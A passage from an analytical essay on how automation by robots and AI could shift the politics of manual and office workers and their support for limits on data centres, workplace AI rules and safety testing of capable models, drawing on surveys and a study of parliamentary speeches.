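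People more exposed to robots were also less satisfied with democracy and less confident that they could influence politics. That fits the leverage argument, since it suggests that people notice when the economy needs them less. These findings don't show how workers respond to gains, because robots brought factory workers few gains.

### Whether office workers would react the same way

Graduates may react to AI as factory workers reacted to robots. Knotz's *Technological vulnerability among the higher-educated* uses a survey of 27 countries from October and November 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. Graduates who thought a robot, software or AI was likely to replace them within five years were more likely than other graduates to favour populist right-wing parties and less likely to favour left-wing ones. Their views on welfare spending explained only a small part of the difference,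 so Knotz suspects that feeling threatened makes people more authoritarian.

Jacobs found no such pattern in his 2026 survey, where fear of losing one's own job to AI had no significant link with voting for right-wing or populist parties. The two studies cover different countries, and Jacobs surveyed workers in general rather than graduates. AI may also mean something different now that many people use it every day. Because the results differ, it is unsafe to assume that office workers will shift to the right as factory workers did.

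Many office workers also own shares. College-educated households hold 85% of shares and mutual funds, according to Morgan Stanley figures that Lichtenberg reports. Rising AI share prices may make up for a smaller pay rise. A 55-year-old manager with a large pension fund could lose some bargaining power at work and still want AI companies to grow quickly.

Her children are in a different position. Households over 55 hold 79% of that wealth, while payroll data show that AI-related job losses have fallen mainly on people in their early twenties. If graduates start to demand limits on AI, the young ones without savings will probably be the first. They tend to live in cities that already lean left, so their anger might build support for parties that want to restrict AI rather than for the radical right.

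Parties differ a great deal in whether they would act on that anger. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) analysed 1.5 million speeches in 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. Of the responses politicians proposed to AI's effects on work, 55% encouraged investment in AI or its adoption, 22% would regulate or restrict it, 21% concerned training, and only 2% concerned compensation for workers who lost out.

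The radical left supported restrictions on AI most clearly. Radical-right parties mostly welcomed AI, as the mainstream right did, even though they had gained voters because of earlier automation. An office worker who lost her job to AI and voted for such a party would therefore be voting, perhaps unknowingly, against rules that might have helped her.

Parties' positions on AI could change. Sacchi and Buzzelli found that radical-right voters were as sensitive to AI's effects on jobs as other voters. A radical-right leader who turned against AI companies would already have supporters in the party. Speeches about AI and work made up less than 1% of all parliamentary speeches in 2026, so most parties have not yet settled their positions.

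### What each economic outcome would mean for each kind of oversight

The next table gives the most likely effect of each of three outcomes for manual workers. These are judgements, because nobody has observed any of the outcomes yet.

| Outcome | Limits on data centres | Rules on AI at work | Safety rules for the most capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting gain in manual pay | Building trades stay opposed, others follow their electricity bills | Manual workers win more through contracts, graduates ask for laws | Little change |
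| Brief gain | Building trades oppose limits until construction slows | Demand rises as good jobs get scarcer | Little direct change, more distrust of politicians |
| Early robots | Building trades lose their reason to oppose limits | Strongest demand, with less power to win | More fear, with less power to act on it |

Manual pay can rise for decades only if AI becomes very good at office work while robots stay bad at physical work. Manual workers would then have a financial interest in slowing robots but not chatbots. An electrician might support a law requiring a licensed person to approve wiring, but oppose a cap on computing power for AI. If manual workers were scarce, they could also refuse intrusive monitoring by threatening to quit, so they would need workplace laws less than graduates would.

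Safety tests would cost manual workers little, even if AI were raising their pay. Suppose AI raises an electrician's pay by 2% a year, and a testing rule delays all of that growth once, by six months. Her pay would then be about 1% lower than otherwise, or $600 a year on a salary of $60,000. The actual loss would be smaller, since firms would keep using existing models while they waited for new ones. If she thinks there is any real chance of an AI disaster, the tests look well worth that loss, and they might also delay robots that could do her job.

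A brief gain would make data centres harder to limit, because the building trades would defend construction most strongly while legislators were deciding whether to allow it. If the work ran out around 2030, just as apprentices who started in 2026 qualified, many tradespeople might change their minds, but by then most of the data centres would already exist.

Manual workers' support for workplace AI rules would probably grow after a brief gain ended. Former office workers would be competing for manual jobs, and AI would be eliminating jobs without visibly creating others. Sacchi and Buzzelli found the most demand for strict rules in a similar scenario. But tradespeople might blame their falling pay on the newcomers rather than on AI. An electrician whose wage fell because former accountants entered the trade might ask for stricter licensing, which would limit that competition but not regulate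 AI.

If robots arrived early, they would affect drivers and warehouse workers first. More unions would probably join the Teamsters in demanding that a human stay in control. They would have the best chance of winning before the robots became reliable, because after that a strike would cost the employer little. Even if they acted in time, they might win little, as Hyundai's workers did.

Early robots should also make people more afraid of AI in general, and so increase support for safety rules. Polls would show a larger majority for testing dangerous models, and a government seeking votes would have good reason to respond. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right, majorities count for less when the government and employers no longer need the people in them. Voters could still elect a party that promised safety rules, but they could no longer back up the demand by striking.
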